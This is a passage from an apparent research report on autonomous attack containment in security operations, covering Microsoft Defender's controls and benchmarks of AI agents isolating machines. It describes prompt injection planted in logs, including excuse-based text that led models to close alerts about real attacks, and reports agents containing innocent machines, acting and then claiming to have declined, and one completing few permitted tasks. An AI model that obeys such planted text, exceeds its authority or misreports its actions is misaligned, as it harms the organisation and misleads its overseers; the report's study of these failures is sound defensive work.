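Precision gives every mistake equal weight and doesn't measure the harm a correct containment can cause. In *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, a SANS research paper, Enriquez (2026) tested what happens when an attacker triggers containment on purpose. Enriquez built a network with 18 accounts and imitated an intruder working through several of them. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), Defender disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's, and nobody could use the domain.

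If the attacker controlled those accounts, each lockout would count as correct in a measure of precision, even though together the lockouts did what a saboteur would want. The test network had only 18 accounts, and a larger organisation would probably have more administrators and some exclusions. Still, the test supports keeping at least one emergency administrator account that Defender cannot disable, and limiting how many accounts any system may disable in an hour. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper.

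Enriquez also describes a 2025 incident in which an employee typed a password into a fake website. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted sign-ins on several devices. The containment was correct, but the analysts could not immediately see that Defender had acted. They mistook the restrictions for a spreading attack and called in the security leadership.

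### What the customer can change

Microsoft sets the same 99% target for every customer, although the costs that determine a sensible threshold differ between customers. For most assets, 99% is stricter than those costs justify. The laptop in the earlier example had a threshold of 16% with a reviewer available, so a customer that relied on Defender alone would miss many worthwhile isolations.

In other cases 99% is too low. Without a reviewer, the right threshold is above 99% when a wrongful containment would do more than 99 times as much harm as a correct one would prevent. That might be true of the only account that can release a hospital's medicine orders. The customer can't raise Microsoft's target to 99.9% for that account, but it can exclude the account altogether, which is equivalent to setting a threshold of 1.

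Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how to exclude user accounts, groups of devices and network addresses. Only a Security Administrator or someone with a higher role may do so. Microsoft advises against exclusions because they leave gaps in protection. An intruder who took over a Security Administrator's account could also exclude other stolen accounts from Defender's automated responses, so a second person should review new exclusions.

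A customer can set devices to full automation, one of three "semi" levels, or no automated response. Microsoft's configuration guide states that automatic attack disruption can act without manual approval even at the semi level. Only "no automated response" exempts the devices, and it also switches off Defender's other automatic investigations on them. A SOC manager who picks the strictest semi level may wrongly believe that a person will approve every containment, because that level is labelled as requiring approval for all folders and its description says that all remediation actions need approval.

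To turn the feature off completely, the customer must open a support case and explain why. Microsoft then stops the automatic actions but continues to send the related alerts. A cautious customer could use this as its own audit mode by comparing the alerts with its analysts' findings, but it would have no automatic containment in the meantime.

Customers have finer control over isolation. Microsoft's *Isolation exclusions* describes rules that keep chosen programs, services or addresses reachable while a machine is isolated. A rule for the company's chat program, for example, would let an employee report a mistaken isolation. Switching on these rules removes Defender's built-in exceptions for Outlook and Teams, so a customer that adds a rule only for its backup tool could cut employees off from both. Rules written for manual isolation also apply to automatic isolation, according to trackr.live.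 A broad rule could let an intruder keep communicating with an isolated machine.

The same blog recommends that the business, not the SOC, decide which machines to exclude, and that the SOC write down who responds when one of them is attacked.

### What the customer can inspect

Defender marks each disrupted incident with a tag and a yellow banner, and shows which accounts and devices it has contained. Its Action center lists the containment actions, and an operator can undo them there. Enriquez's analysts might have avoided their false emergency if someone had taught them where to find these records.

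Prinos and Brush found that an operator can set Defender's automation levels and exclusions but cannot see the classifier behind each user containment, and so cannot tell why Defender made a particular decision. They also had to release contained users by hand in Microsoft's portal because no API was available, which becomes a serious nuisance when several hundred accounts are contained.

Defender's behaviour can also change when the customer has changed nothing. Over two days in May 2026, Prinos and Brush used the same settings in two tests and recorded 111 blocked actions by contained users in one and 991 in the other. New types of blocking also appeared during their nine-day study. The increase is less significant than it looks because containing a single account can produce hundreds of blocked actions. Alerts left over from earlier tests may also have raised Defender's estimate of the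 risk. When the researchers began clearing old alerts between tests, the starting counts dropped to 2 and 71. A SOC that tests Defender once cannot assume it will respond the same way next month.

A customer can check Microsoft's precision claim against its own incidents, but most will have too few. A customer would need about 300 disruptions, all correct, to say with 95% confidence that precision in its own network was at least 99%. This is because a detector that is right 99% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 299 independent cases right in a row. With 20 disruptions, all correct, the customer could say with the same confidence only that precision was at least about 86%. A customer with too few incidents has to rely on Microsoft's average across all its customers, whose networks may be very different.

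### Other products and their limits

Microsoft also sells a service in which its own experts respond to attacks. With the customer's permission, they can isolate machines, quarantine files, disable users and soft-delete emails. The experts use their judgement to decide when to act, with no numerical threshold. The customer can exclude devices and users here too. If an excluded device or user needs a response, the experts notify the customer and provide the evidence and the steps to take, and the customer decides whether to act.

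Microsoft's Project Perception, announced in July 2026, divides the work among AI agents. Red agents look for possible attack routes, blue agents judge which findings matter, and green agents take corrective action, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* (2026). Google released a similar set of agents in May.

Microsoft left autonomous remediation out of the preview that began in August. *Microsoft's Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert* (Montenegro, 2026) explains that the company planned to add reversible actions, such as isolating a machine, later in the year and to keep human approval for riskier ones, such as patching. Microsoft therefore launched its new agents with less authority than its older detectors, even though the agents can reason about a wider range of problems. This order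 makes sense because only the detectors have a measured record so far.

Blackpoint Cyber, which sells managed security services, gave its SOC Agent authority over accounts from the start. The agent went on general sale in July 2026 and autonomously contains "high-confidence identity threats" in Microsoft 365 and Google's equivalent, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). "High-confidence" could refer to measured precision, a model's score for itself or a hand-written rule. A buyer should ask which it is, whether containment is on by default and who can reverse it at night.

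Vendors other than Microsoft also sell products with hidden logic and coarse controls. Prinos and Brush describe the automatic components of leading products, including those of CrowdStrike and SentinelOne, as proprietary systems that customers control through organisation-wide switches, though they tested only Microsoft's Defender. ThreatDown customers can use groups to control more precisely which computers the product may isolate, but not to set the level of certainty required for isolation.

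A product can also gain authority without any change to the customer's settings. In late 2025, Microsoft added predictive shielding, which restricts machines that an attacker has not yet reached but might. Microsoft applies the same confidence principles to it as to attack disruption, but precision is harder to measure for a prediction. If Defender restricts a machine and the attacker never arrives, the restriction may have worked, or the machine may never have been a target.

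A year later, Microsoft announced vulnerability shielding, which protects systems with known flaws until the customer can patch them. The preview is on by default, and Microsoft says it applies controls autonomously during an attack. If an accountable person approved attack disruption when it could only disable accounts and contain devices, that person has to follow the release notes and decide whether the original approval covers each new action.

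## What tests show about AI agents allowed to contain attacks

In simulated attacks, AI agents that can isolate machines usually find the real threat, but they also contain machines and domains that had no part in it. Few researchers have measured this, and most grade the agent's written account of an attack, which shows whether it understood the evidence but not whether it would have isolated the right machine. The most detailed production figures, from Microsoft, are for an agent that raises alerts but doesn't contain attacks.

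### The OpenSec simulator

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) describes a simulator that lets an AI agent contain an attack in progress. In each episode, an attacker sends a phishing email, uses a stolen password, moves to another machine, reads data and tries to send it out. A second AI model plays the attacker but can choose only moves that fit the current stage.

The defending agent has 15 steps. At each step it can search the logs, open an email or an alert, isolate a computer, block a domain, reset a user's account, or submit a report and finish. The attack continues while the agent investigates. Every episode also contains prompt injection planted in the material the agent reads.

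A fixed program compares the agent's actions with an answer key. An agent that writes "isolate this computer" in its report gets no credit for containment unless it also isolates the computer.

Barnes ran four models through 40 episodes each. The table includes the evidence-gated action rate, the share of containment actions that came after the agent had retrieved trusted evidence about the target. If an agent isolates a computer before finding a log entry that mentions it, the action fails this test even if the computer was the right one.

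| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Evidence-gated action rate | Average step of first containment | Wrong actions per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 9.0 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 10.6 | 0.44 |

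Barnes reports in the post *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026) that every model identified the real threat when it acted, but also contained things it should not have. GPT-5.2 regularly blocked harmless billing and human resources domains, and isolated the machine an intruder would be expected to move to. Barnes thinks the models follow response habits learned in training, because they all began with the same three queries whatever the case. That would explain the low evidence rates, but the test cannot confirm it.

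Some of these errors might be defensible in a real SOC. Isolating a machine before an intruder reaches it resembles Microsoft's predictive shielding, but OpenSec counts this as an error if the machine is not in the answer key.

### What the error rates count

The headline range of 45% to 82.5% is the share of episodes with at least one wrong containment. An episode with three correct actions and one mistake counts the same as one with only mistakes. Barnes's post describes the counted episodes as ones the models "should have left alone", which is misleading because every episode contains a real attack that the agent should stop.

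The last column of the table, the ratio of wrong actions to correct ones, gives a better idea of how often an action was wrong. Barnes calls this ratio "blast radius", although it doesn't measure how much harm the mistakes do. A ratio of about 0.43 means that roughly three actions in ten (43 out of every 143) were wrong.

By that measure the four models are almost identical, with 30% to 31% of their actions wrong. They differ mainly in how often they act. Claude Sonnet 4.5 contained something in 25 of its 40 episodes and made a mistake in 18 of those (72%). DeepSeek v3.2 made a mistake in 70% of the episodes in which it acted, Gemini 3 Flash in 77% and GPT-5.2 in 83%. Claude's headline rate is low largely because it contained nothing in the other 15 episodes, and in all 15 the attacker reached the final stage of stealing data.

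About seven in ten of GPT-5.2's actions were correct, but fewer than four in ten followed trusted evidence about the target. So at least three in ten hit the right target without such evidence, and an agent that acts this way will eventually guess the wrong target.

OpenSec's figure of seven correct actions in ten is not comparable with the 99% precision that Microsoft claims for Defender's containment. Microsoft's detectors act only on patterns that Microsoft has already measured, and can ignore everything else. Every OpenSec episode contains an attack and hostile instructions, so none tests whether an agent would correctly do nothing about a false alarm. Agents might do better on ordinary attacks without such instructions, or worse in a SOC where most alerts are false.

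The percentages are also imprecise. With 40 independent episodes, Claude Sonnet 4.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 60%. The episodes may not all be independent, because Barnes reports 20 evaluation scenarios at the standard difficulty level in one place and 40 in another. If there were only 20, each model may have faced every scenario twice.

The published results have also changed a lot. A version of the paper dated 3 February 2026 puts the rate of wrongful containment at 97% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, 90% for DeepSeek and 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both versions report that agents contain too much, but the exact rates depend heavily on how Barnes ran the test.

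### How the scoring favours extra actions

OpenSec gives an agent 1 point for each correct containment and deducts 0.5 for each wrong one. If an action has a probability p of being correct, it raises the expected score when

p − 0.5(1 − p) > 0

which means p > 1/3. Each step also costs 0.1 points, which raises the threshold to 0.4. But according to *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), the deduction stops at 1 point for each type of action. After two wrong isolations, another one costs only the 0.1 for the step, so it is worth trying if it has more than a 10% chance of being right.

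The threshold is the same for a meeting-room laptop and the only domain controller. OpenSec deducts nothing when an agent misses the attack, but the agent doesn't earn the points available for stopping it.

Barnes tested the four commercial models as released, so this scoring did not cause them to act too readily. But it makes their total scores a poor guide to safety. In the February version, GPT-5.2 had the highest total of the four even though it made a wrong containment in 97% of episodes.

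The scoring matters more when developers use it for training. Barnes used it to train a small open model, which then contained something in 75% of episodes and made a mistake in 70%. It was therefore wrong at least once in nearly every episode where it acted, and it contained fewer than half of the correct targets. Barnes concludes that training should eventually penalise missed attacks and reward an agent for finding evidence before it acts.

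OpenSec has no human baseline, so it is unclear whether an analyst given 15 steps and the same misleading evidence would make fewer mistakes. The settings may also have limited the models' performance. Barnes capped each reply at 600 tokens (a few hundred words) and did not request extended reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used none. A SOC would probably let an agent reason at greater length before allowing it to isolate a server.

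### Planted instructions

Barnes sorted the planted instructions into three kinds. Crude ones tell the agent to ignore its previous instructions. Contextual ones imitate ordinary SOC material, such as a security advisory or log entry that names an innocent domain. Complex ones use several steps or languages.

Crude instructions affected at most 7.5% of episodes for any of the eight models Barnes eventually tested, and complex instructions affected at most 15%. Contextual instructions were more effective, affecting 45% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 42.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 25% each for GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 15% each for DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 Codex.

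These rates may overstate the danger. OpenSec records a violation when an agent's tool call contains text that matches the planted material, such as a domain name that appears nowhere else. An agent could therefore count as compromised for searching the logs to check a suspicious domain, as a careful analyst would.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* also found that believable excuses work better than orders at getting a model to close alerts about real attacks. In its simulation, an attacker rewrote fields such as a program's command line. The successful texts gave excuses, such as a debugging tool being "authorized by the SRE team for a production hotfix". Within eight attempts, the attacker got a small Gemini model to close 56% of the cases it had not already closed on its own. The larger Gemini 4 closed 17% after one attempt and still 17% after four. Telling a model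 to ignore instructions in its data does not help much against such excuses, because they contain no instructions.

### Newer models

Barnes later tested four more models, and the results as of 19 February 2026 show no steady improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked for trusted evidence before 72.2% of its actions, more often than any other model, but still made a wrong containment in 92.5% of episodes. Claude Opus 4.6 made one in 97.5% of episodes, GPT-5.2 Codex in 60% and Kimi K2.5 in 45%.

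The agents rank differently by the share of their actions that were wrong, which was about 17% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 41% for Kimi K2.5 and 44% for Claude Opus 4.6. A SOC comparing agents therefore needs both figures, along with the number of attacks each agent failed to stop.

Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the results cannot be used to predict how today's agents would perform. They do show that a more capable model can be worse at leaving uncompromised machines alone. A SOC should repeat such tests whenever a supplier changes the model behind an agent.

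### Agents and people defending the same network

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with humans, which OpenSec does not. An automated hacking tool attacked a network of 37 virtual machines for two hours at a time. Simulated employees set off false alerts by sending emails and opening files. The defender could shut down a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

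Nyberg and colleagues trained the agents, which were not language models, by trial and error in a simpler simulation, then moved them to the network without further training. One agent trained with false and missing alerts in 1% of cases. The researchers compared the agents with a fixed rule that acted on every alert, with doing nothing, and with five people experienced in log analysis.

Every machine had a value for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The total penalty grew while the attacker controlled a machine or the defender kept it offline, so lower totals are better. The table gives average totals with simulated employees present.

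| Defender | Attacker heading for one target | Attacker exploring widely |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Agent trained without false alerts | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained with false alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the attacker with one target, doing nothing cost less than using any of the automated defenders and about the same as using people. The better agent limited the attack more than the people did, with attack costs of 1,655 compared with 2,141, but it caused disruption costing 4,157, about five times the people's 815. Against the attacker that explored widely, the people did better on both attack and disruption costs.

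Against the single-target attacker, the agent trained with false alerts cost less than half as much as the agent trained without them, because it waited more often. Training without false alerts seems to teach an agent to treat every alert as real. Even the agent trained with false alerts encountered fewer of them in training than on the network, where a false alert for each type of attack step had, on average, a 3.3% chance of appearing at each check.

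The comparison with people is based on only three participants against one attacker and two against the other. The design also penalises mistakes heavily, because neither of the defender's two commands restored a machine. A wrong shutdown in the first ten minutes kept adding to the cost until the end, whereas a real SOC could reverse it after a complaint. The results are weak evidence about language models, but they show that an agent can be good at stopping an intruder and still cost an organisation more than the intruder would.

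### Triage and investigation scores

Agents score well when they only have to judge an alert. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that an agent recognised 97.1% of real attacks and rejected 73.4% of false alarms across 794 test cases. It also reports that human analysts reject 70% to 80% of false alarms, about the same as the agent.

Those rates would not make it safe to let the agent act on its own verdicts. In the earlier example of a detector with 8% precision, about 1,000 of 1,090 alerts were false. An agent with these rates would accept 87 of the 90 real attacks, but also 266 of the false alarms. If it took a containment action on every alert it accepted, about three-quarters of those actions would be responses to false alarms.

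An agent can avoid that problem by closing more alerts, but it then misses attacks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Gemini 4 reduced false alerts from 32.7 a day to 3.3. It also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected, so no analyst would have seen those attacks. The small Gemini model did the same for 17 of them.

Restricting in advance which alerts the model could close worked better. A redesigned system with better detection rules sent the riskiest alerts directly to analysts and let Gemini 4 close the others only if it was at least 90% confident that they were harmless. Over three simulated periods, the system detected 127 of 209 attacks, of which only 25 depended on Gemini 4's verdict. Gemini 4 dismissed none of those 25 and still reduced false alerts from 17.8 a day to 5.8. In three new periods, it dismissed 4 of the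 23 attacks that depended on its verdict. Detection was a larger weakness, since the whole system found only 17% of attacks of types not used to tune it.

The same paper describes the reverse of OpenSec's scoring problem. The developer gave a small model 1 point for closing a false alert and nothing for sending it to a person. For a real attack, the model lost 1 point for closing the alert and earned 0.5 for sending it to a person. If p is the probability of an attack, the expected score is 1 − 2p for closing the alert and 0.5p for sending it to a person, so closing scores better whenever p is below 0.4. A SOC would normally want a person to look at an alert with a 39% chance of being real. After training with these rewards, the model wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack in six runs, up from 36%. The rewards are a plausible cause, though the experiment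 did not isolate their effect.

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested longer investigations. It gave 23 models disk copies and security alerts from ten compromised cloud servers and asked for a report and a repair plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 72.4% across finding problems and planning repairs, and no model found every problem and planned every repair for even one server. All the models were better at finding problems than at planning repairs, GPT-5.5 by 34.7 percentage points.

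On average, the models found only 58.8% of the mechanisms that let an intruder return, compared with 75.4% of the malicious items from the intrusion itself. An agent that disabled one account based on such an investigation might leave the intruder another way in. Three AI models graded the written repair plans, and no agent carried one out, so the scores do not measure how much damage the repairs might have caused.

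High scores can also reflect memory. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on 31 questions from a public competition run by the software company Splunk. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points with access to the logs. It still earned 50% without the logs or any other tools, probably because its training data included parts of the competition. Claude Fable 5 scored 88.4% with the tools and only 14.6% without them, so its result is better evidence that it could investigate.

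More searching did not reliably raise scores. Claude Fable 5 made 309 tool calls over the whole test, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,450 and scored 73%. Doubling DeepSeek's budget raised its score by less than one percentage point. A SOC therefore cannot assume that an agent has found the evidence it needs just because it has run many searches.

In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the effect of models remembering cases by rewriting public training cases, replacing names and checking results on cases published after the models' training ended. They also removed clues from the questions, asking, for example, whether there was any evidence of scanning rather than which address had scanned the network. Of the 11 models tested, newer ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did significantly better than older ones, especially on complex cases.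 The researchers assumed that all the necessary evidence was intact and available, which an intruder would try to prevent.

### Microsoft's detection agent in production

Evidence from working SOCs avoids some of these problems. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes the Dynamic Threat Detection Agent, which Microsoft has deployed to tens of thousands of organisations. The agent starts with an incident Defender has found and looks for parts of the attack the existing alerts missed. It gathers logs into a timeline, proposes explanations, and searches for evidence for and against each one. If it finds something new, it raises an alert that names the machines and accounts involved and suggests a response.

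Over 120 days, customers in 208 organisations graded 1,088 of these alerts and marked 871 as correct, a precision of 80.1%. Precision was 81% for activity after a break-in but 72.9% for the break-in itself, when there is less evidence and an unusual sign-in may be harmless. Some errors were alerts about administrators whose ordinary work looked like an attack.

Customers chose which alerts to grade, so the sample may not represent the rest. They may have been more likely to grade irritating mistakes or alerts that revealed serious attacks. But no small group of customers dominated the results. The ten organisations that graded the most alerts supplied only 23% of the graded alerts.

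The production figures come from GPT-4.1. In a separate test on ten complex incidents, Microsoft hid some of the alerts and checked whether the agent could rediscover the activity behind them. With the newer GPT-5.4, the agent recovered 66% of the hidden activity, and 97% of its alerts were correct. The newer model did better overall than GPT-4.1, but the test covered only ten incidents, all of them complex, so it does not establish that precision in production would rise to 97%.

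The agent took a median of 28 minutes to investigate an incident, almost as long as the 29 minutes criminal intruders took on average to reach a second system in CrowdStrike's data. At that speed, the agent is better suited to finding what faster defences missed than to making the first containment decision.

Customers graded each alert but not the response it suggested, so an analyst could mark an alert as correct because the attack was real and still refuse to isolate the server it named. Suppose 80% of an agent's alerts are real and, as in OpenSec, 70% of its actions during a real attack hit the right target. If it took one action after each alert, only 56% of those actions would be right. In the earlier example, 56% would be enough for the agent to isolate a laptop without asking, but not a server during a slow attack. At 80%, it could isolate either without asking.

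## What the system should do when data or context are unreliable

An agent's past precision is a poor guide when its data are worse than usual, or when a case differs from those the accountable person had in mind. The agent should first try to resolve the problem with a quick check. If that fails, it should take a smaller action, ask a person, or hold, which means leaving the system alone but still watching it. The right choice depends mainly on which machine or account is involved.

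### Four kinds of data fault

Telemetry can be missing, late, wrong or hostile. Each fault can make an innocent machine look compromised or hide a real attack.

Data are missing when a sensor stops reporting or the SOC never collected its logs. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from only 10 of its 12 directory servers and so cannot see an attack on the other two. Mohsin and colleagues add that gaps in domain controllers' logs can hide an intruder's movement between machines. Missing data can also cause false containment. In the finance case, if the SOC never receives the record that the employee passed the second sign-in check, a genuine sign-in from a hotel looks like someone using a stolen password.

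Data are late when records arrive after the agent needs them. If a log is delayed by 20 minutes, an intruder can finish copying files before the log shows the first copy. Late data also cause false containment when the facts have changed since the event was recorded. Networks lend addresses to computers for limited periods, so an address that belonged to an infected laptop at 2:00 may belong to a healthy one at 2:20. Inconsistent clocks can cause false containment too. If one log uses local time and another uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), two sign-ins an hour apart can appear simultaneous, as if one employee were in two cities at once. *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, from ASD's ACSC, recommends using UTC and a trustworthy time source on all systems.

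Data can arrive on time but be false or misleading. An asset list, which records what each device is for and who owns it, goes out of date when a technician moves a computer from the sales office to a nurses' station without updating the list. An agent might then isolate the computer as an ordinary workstation. If the list shows a working server as retired, the agent may dismiss alerts about it. Errors are especially likely where people type in the records. *How Good is Your Data?* (2019) cites an interview study of threat-intelligence platforms, which found that manually entered information was very prone to errors because the platforms checked so little of it.

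An IP address can be misleading even when the log records it correctly. If many employees share one, an intruder using it can look like a known employee. Blocking that address because of one infected laptop also cuts off everyone else who uses it.

Hostile data contain something an attacker wrote. Anyone who can reach a sign-in page can choose a username that appears in its log, and anyone who sends an email chooses its subject line. An attacker can use this to plant false evidence, for example by entering wrong passwords for the finance director's account until a rule disables it. False evidence can fool a simple playbook as well as an AI agent, but prompt injection only works on a system that interprets the text it reads.

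In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an attack different logs can prove. They reconstructed 56 published attacks, surrounded them with normal activity and then hid some of the logs. In the ten attacks used in the main tests, the full logs could prove 97.3% of the attacker's steps. Logs from the computers alone could prove 85.3%, and network logs alone 37.3%. Deleting older logs from the full set on typical schedules reduced the share from 97.3% to 65.3%. The logs were synthetic, so the exact shares will differ elsewhere, but the results suggest that a SOC loses far more evidence when its computer logs are missing than when its network logs are.

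### When a case falls outside the grant

A context boundary is the limit of the conditions for which the accountable person approved a grant. Outside those conditions, the agent can reach the wrong conclusion from accurate records because its thresholds and permissions were designed for a different setting.

After a merger, an agent might have 3,000 more computers to watch. If the acquired company's administrators use a remote-control tool that the buyer bans, the agent may mistake their daily work for an intrusion. The SOC also has no closed cases from the new unit to use in recalibrating the agent's scores. ASD's ACSC warns that badly configured automation can isolate systems in response to normal behaviour. It says automated response is usually unsuitable for organisations that lack an established SIEM or an experienced security team. The acquired company may lack these even if the buyer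 has them, so the agent should start at a lower autonomy level on the acquired computers.

A planned penetration test, in which specialists attack an organisation's systems to find weaknesses, produces real signs of an attack without the usual harm. If the agent contains the testers, it may end the exercise early, though some exercises are meant to test containment. But telling the agent to ignore all suspicious activity during the test would help a real intruder go unnoticed. A safer exemption names the testers' accounts and addresses, the systems they may attack and the time the test ends. The agent should read the exemption from a record that only authorised staff can edit, because an intruder could claim to be a tester.

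During a maintenance window, updates may restart hundreds of machines, take their sensors offline and change thousands of files, much as ransomware would. Isolating a server halfway through an update could leave it unusable. The agent needs a list of the machines the maintenance covers, since bulk file changes on any other machine are still suspicious.

Many organisations grant the system authority over every machine except those on an exclusion list. This is a weakness because the grant also covers devices that nobody knew about. If the grant instead lists the groups it covers, a new device is left out until somebody adds it.

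Evidence is often weakest for industrial and medical equipment, where a mistake could do the most harm. ASD's ACSC notes that many industrial devices cannot produce detailed logs, and that excessive logging can disrupt them. It recommends recording their network traffic instead. If network logs provide as little evidence in a factory as they did in *APTInvestBench*, an agent would have to judge a furnace controller on weaker evidence than it would have for a laptop.

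### Whether agents notice the gap

A SOC cannot rely on an agent to notice these problems unprompted. In *EpiSEM-Bench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 300 pairs of tasks, such as deleting a retired database. The action was allowed in one version of each task but prohibited in the other because of a fact such as a failed backup. The researchers then hid relevant facts from the agents without telling them anything false.

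| Model | Prohibited action with all facts visible | With relevant facts hidden | With hidden facts available on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 3.0% | 21.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.3% | 33.3% | 15.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.0% | 45.7% | 9.3% |

The percentages show the share of tasks in which the model took a prohibited action in at least one test, with each test hiding different facts. This makes the middle column higher than the rate across individual tests. For GPT-6-Luna, an average of 7.9% of the tests on each task led to a prohibited action.

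Being able to request the hidden facts made all ten models safer, but some models often acted before asking. GPT-6-Luna stayed safe partly by doing less, completing only 51% of the allowed tasks even with every fact visible. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash retrieved the missing facts and then handled both versions correctly in 58.4% of cases, compared with 30.5% for GPT-6-Luna. Most of the models were small and fast, and the tasks did not come from a SOC, so larger models might do better at containment. Still, an agent that can check a fact will not always do so, which is a good reason to make the check compulsory.

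Agents seem to handle conflicting evidence worse than a broken tool. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also used pairs of tasks, one in which the agent should act and one in which it should decline or ask. Across 17 models, agents got both tasks right in about 56% of pairs when a tool failed, but in only 28% when two pieces of evidence disagreed. By analogy, a security agent is more likely to stop when a sensor returns an error than when the asset list contradicts data from the machine itself.

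Where agents could discover the problem only while working, 74% of the failures to stop came after the agent had seen the warning. In 2.6% of all the tests that called for restraint, the agent acted and then said it had declined, so a SOC should confirm what an agent did from the security tool's own records. In another 17.8% of these tests, the agent took no action but did not say that anything was wrong, which in a SOC could leave a suspicious case with nobody working on it.

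Agents also adapt poorly when the available logs change. In one investigation by Wang, Li and colleagues, an agent found the records showing which program had created a malicious file. When the researchers removed the network logs but kept those records, the agent queried a web log that was no longer available, although it had received a list of the available sources. It never found the records.

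Even a correct conclusion may go further than the evidence allows. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right cause in 84% of cases involving accidents, defects and outages, but 91% of its answers stated as fact something the evidence only suggested. It also gave a definite cause in 17 of 41 cases that official investigators had left undetermined. Similarly, a security agent may be right about which computer an intruder is using, but its certainty does not show that it has checked.

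### Six checks before an action

A SOC can enforce checks by having the software that carries out the agent's orders reject any order that has not passed them. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, tested this kind of enforcement in 144 scenarios with seven model families. It blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and left the agents usable in 75% to 92% of the scenarios where they had permission to act. Roughly one in ten hazardous actions still got through, so a SOC that enforces checks still needs to limit what the agent can do.

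Their design matches the response to what is missing. If an order lacks a required detail, the agent asks for it by name. If the agent can't confirm a fact, it makes one limited check and then hands the case over. If it lacks approval for a high-impact action, it explains the consequences and requests approval. The limit on checking is particularly useful in a SOC, where an agent could otherwise keep searching while the intruder works.

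The table applies the same idea to containment.

| Check | What the agent must establish | Response if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Source health | The sensors that should have seen the attack are working | Gather more from another source, and do not treat silence as proof of safety |
| Freshness | The records are recent enough for this decision | Query the machine or directory directly, or take a narrower action |
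| Independent corroboration | A second source supports the finding, and the same error or intruder is unlikely to have affected both | Gather more once, then take a narrower action or ask |
| Target identity | The name, address and account belong to the intended target now | Hold any action against that target until this is settled |
| Asset importance | Somebody has recorded what the target does and who depends on it | Take a narrower action and ask |
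| Known changes | No test, maintenance or reorganisation explains the activity | Ask the person responsible for the change |

How fresh a record must be depends on how quickly the information in it changes. A record of a computer's owner may stay correct for months, an address assignment for hours, and a list of open sessions for only minutes. A single freshness limit for all data would reject accurate ownership records or accept outdated session lists.

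Alerts corroborate each other only if they come from separate sources, so the system should count two alerts from one sensor log as one. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that agents consider how far they can trust each source and confirm critical facts against several. Records from the suspect computer deserve less trust because an intruder who controls it may have altered them. A firewall's record of that computer's connections is harder to alter from the computer itself.

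The agent should not carry out an action when the target is uncertain, however strong the other evidence is. Even when an intruder is almost certainly on the network, the agent could isolate the wrong computer.

### An unknown owner and a log 20 minutes old

At 2.20 am, a firewall reports that a computer is sending an unusual amount of data to an unfamiliar address. The agent may isolate ordinary workstations without approval, but the asset list gives no owner or purpose for this computer, and its latest EDR record is 20 minutes old.

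The agent first compares the computer with others nearby. Every computer in the building is 20 minutes behind, so the likely cause is a delay in the system that collects the logs. If only this one were behind, an intruder might have stopped its sensor. The agent then queries this computer's sensor directly and gets a current list of running programs, one of which is compressing files and sending them to the address the firewall reported.

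That reply solves the freshness problem, and the firewall provides separate corroboration. The network's address records show that the computer has had the same address since midnight, so the agent has the right target. The change calendar lists no test or maintenance, but it covers only the central IT department, so the traffic could still be a backup that another team set up. The agent estimates the probability of an attack at 50%.

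For a known laptop, 50% would be well above the earlier threshold of 16% for acting without asking. But suppose there is a one-in-five chance that this computer is an important server. With the earlier invented costs for a laptop and a server, the expected disruption from a wrong isolation is

0.8 × 2,000 + 0.2 × 200,000 = 41,600

The expected loss that isolation would avert in a real attack is

0.8 × 50,000 + 0.2 × 500,000 = 140,000

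If a review costs 50 and a fifth of the avoidable loss occurs during it, the threshold is

(41,600 − 50)/(41,600 + 0.2 × 140,000) ≈ 0.60

The agent should therefore ask before isolating the computer. If it learned that the chance of the computer being a server was only one in 20, the threshold would fall to about 0.45 and the agent could isolate it without asking. Finding out what the computer does may be more useful than searching the logs again.

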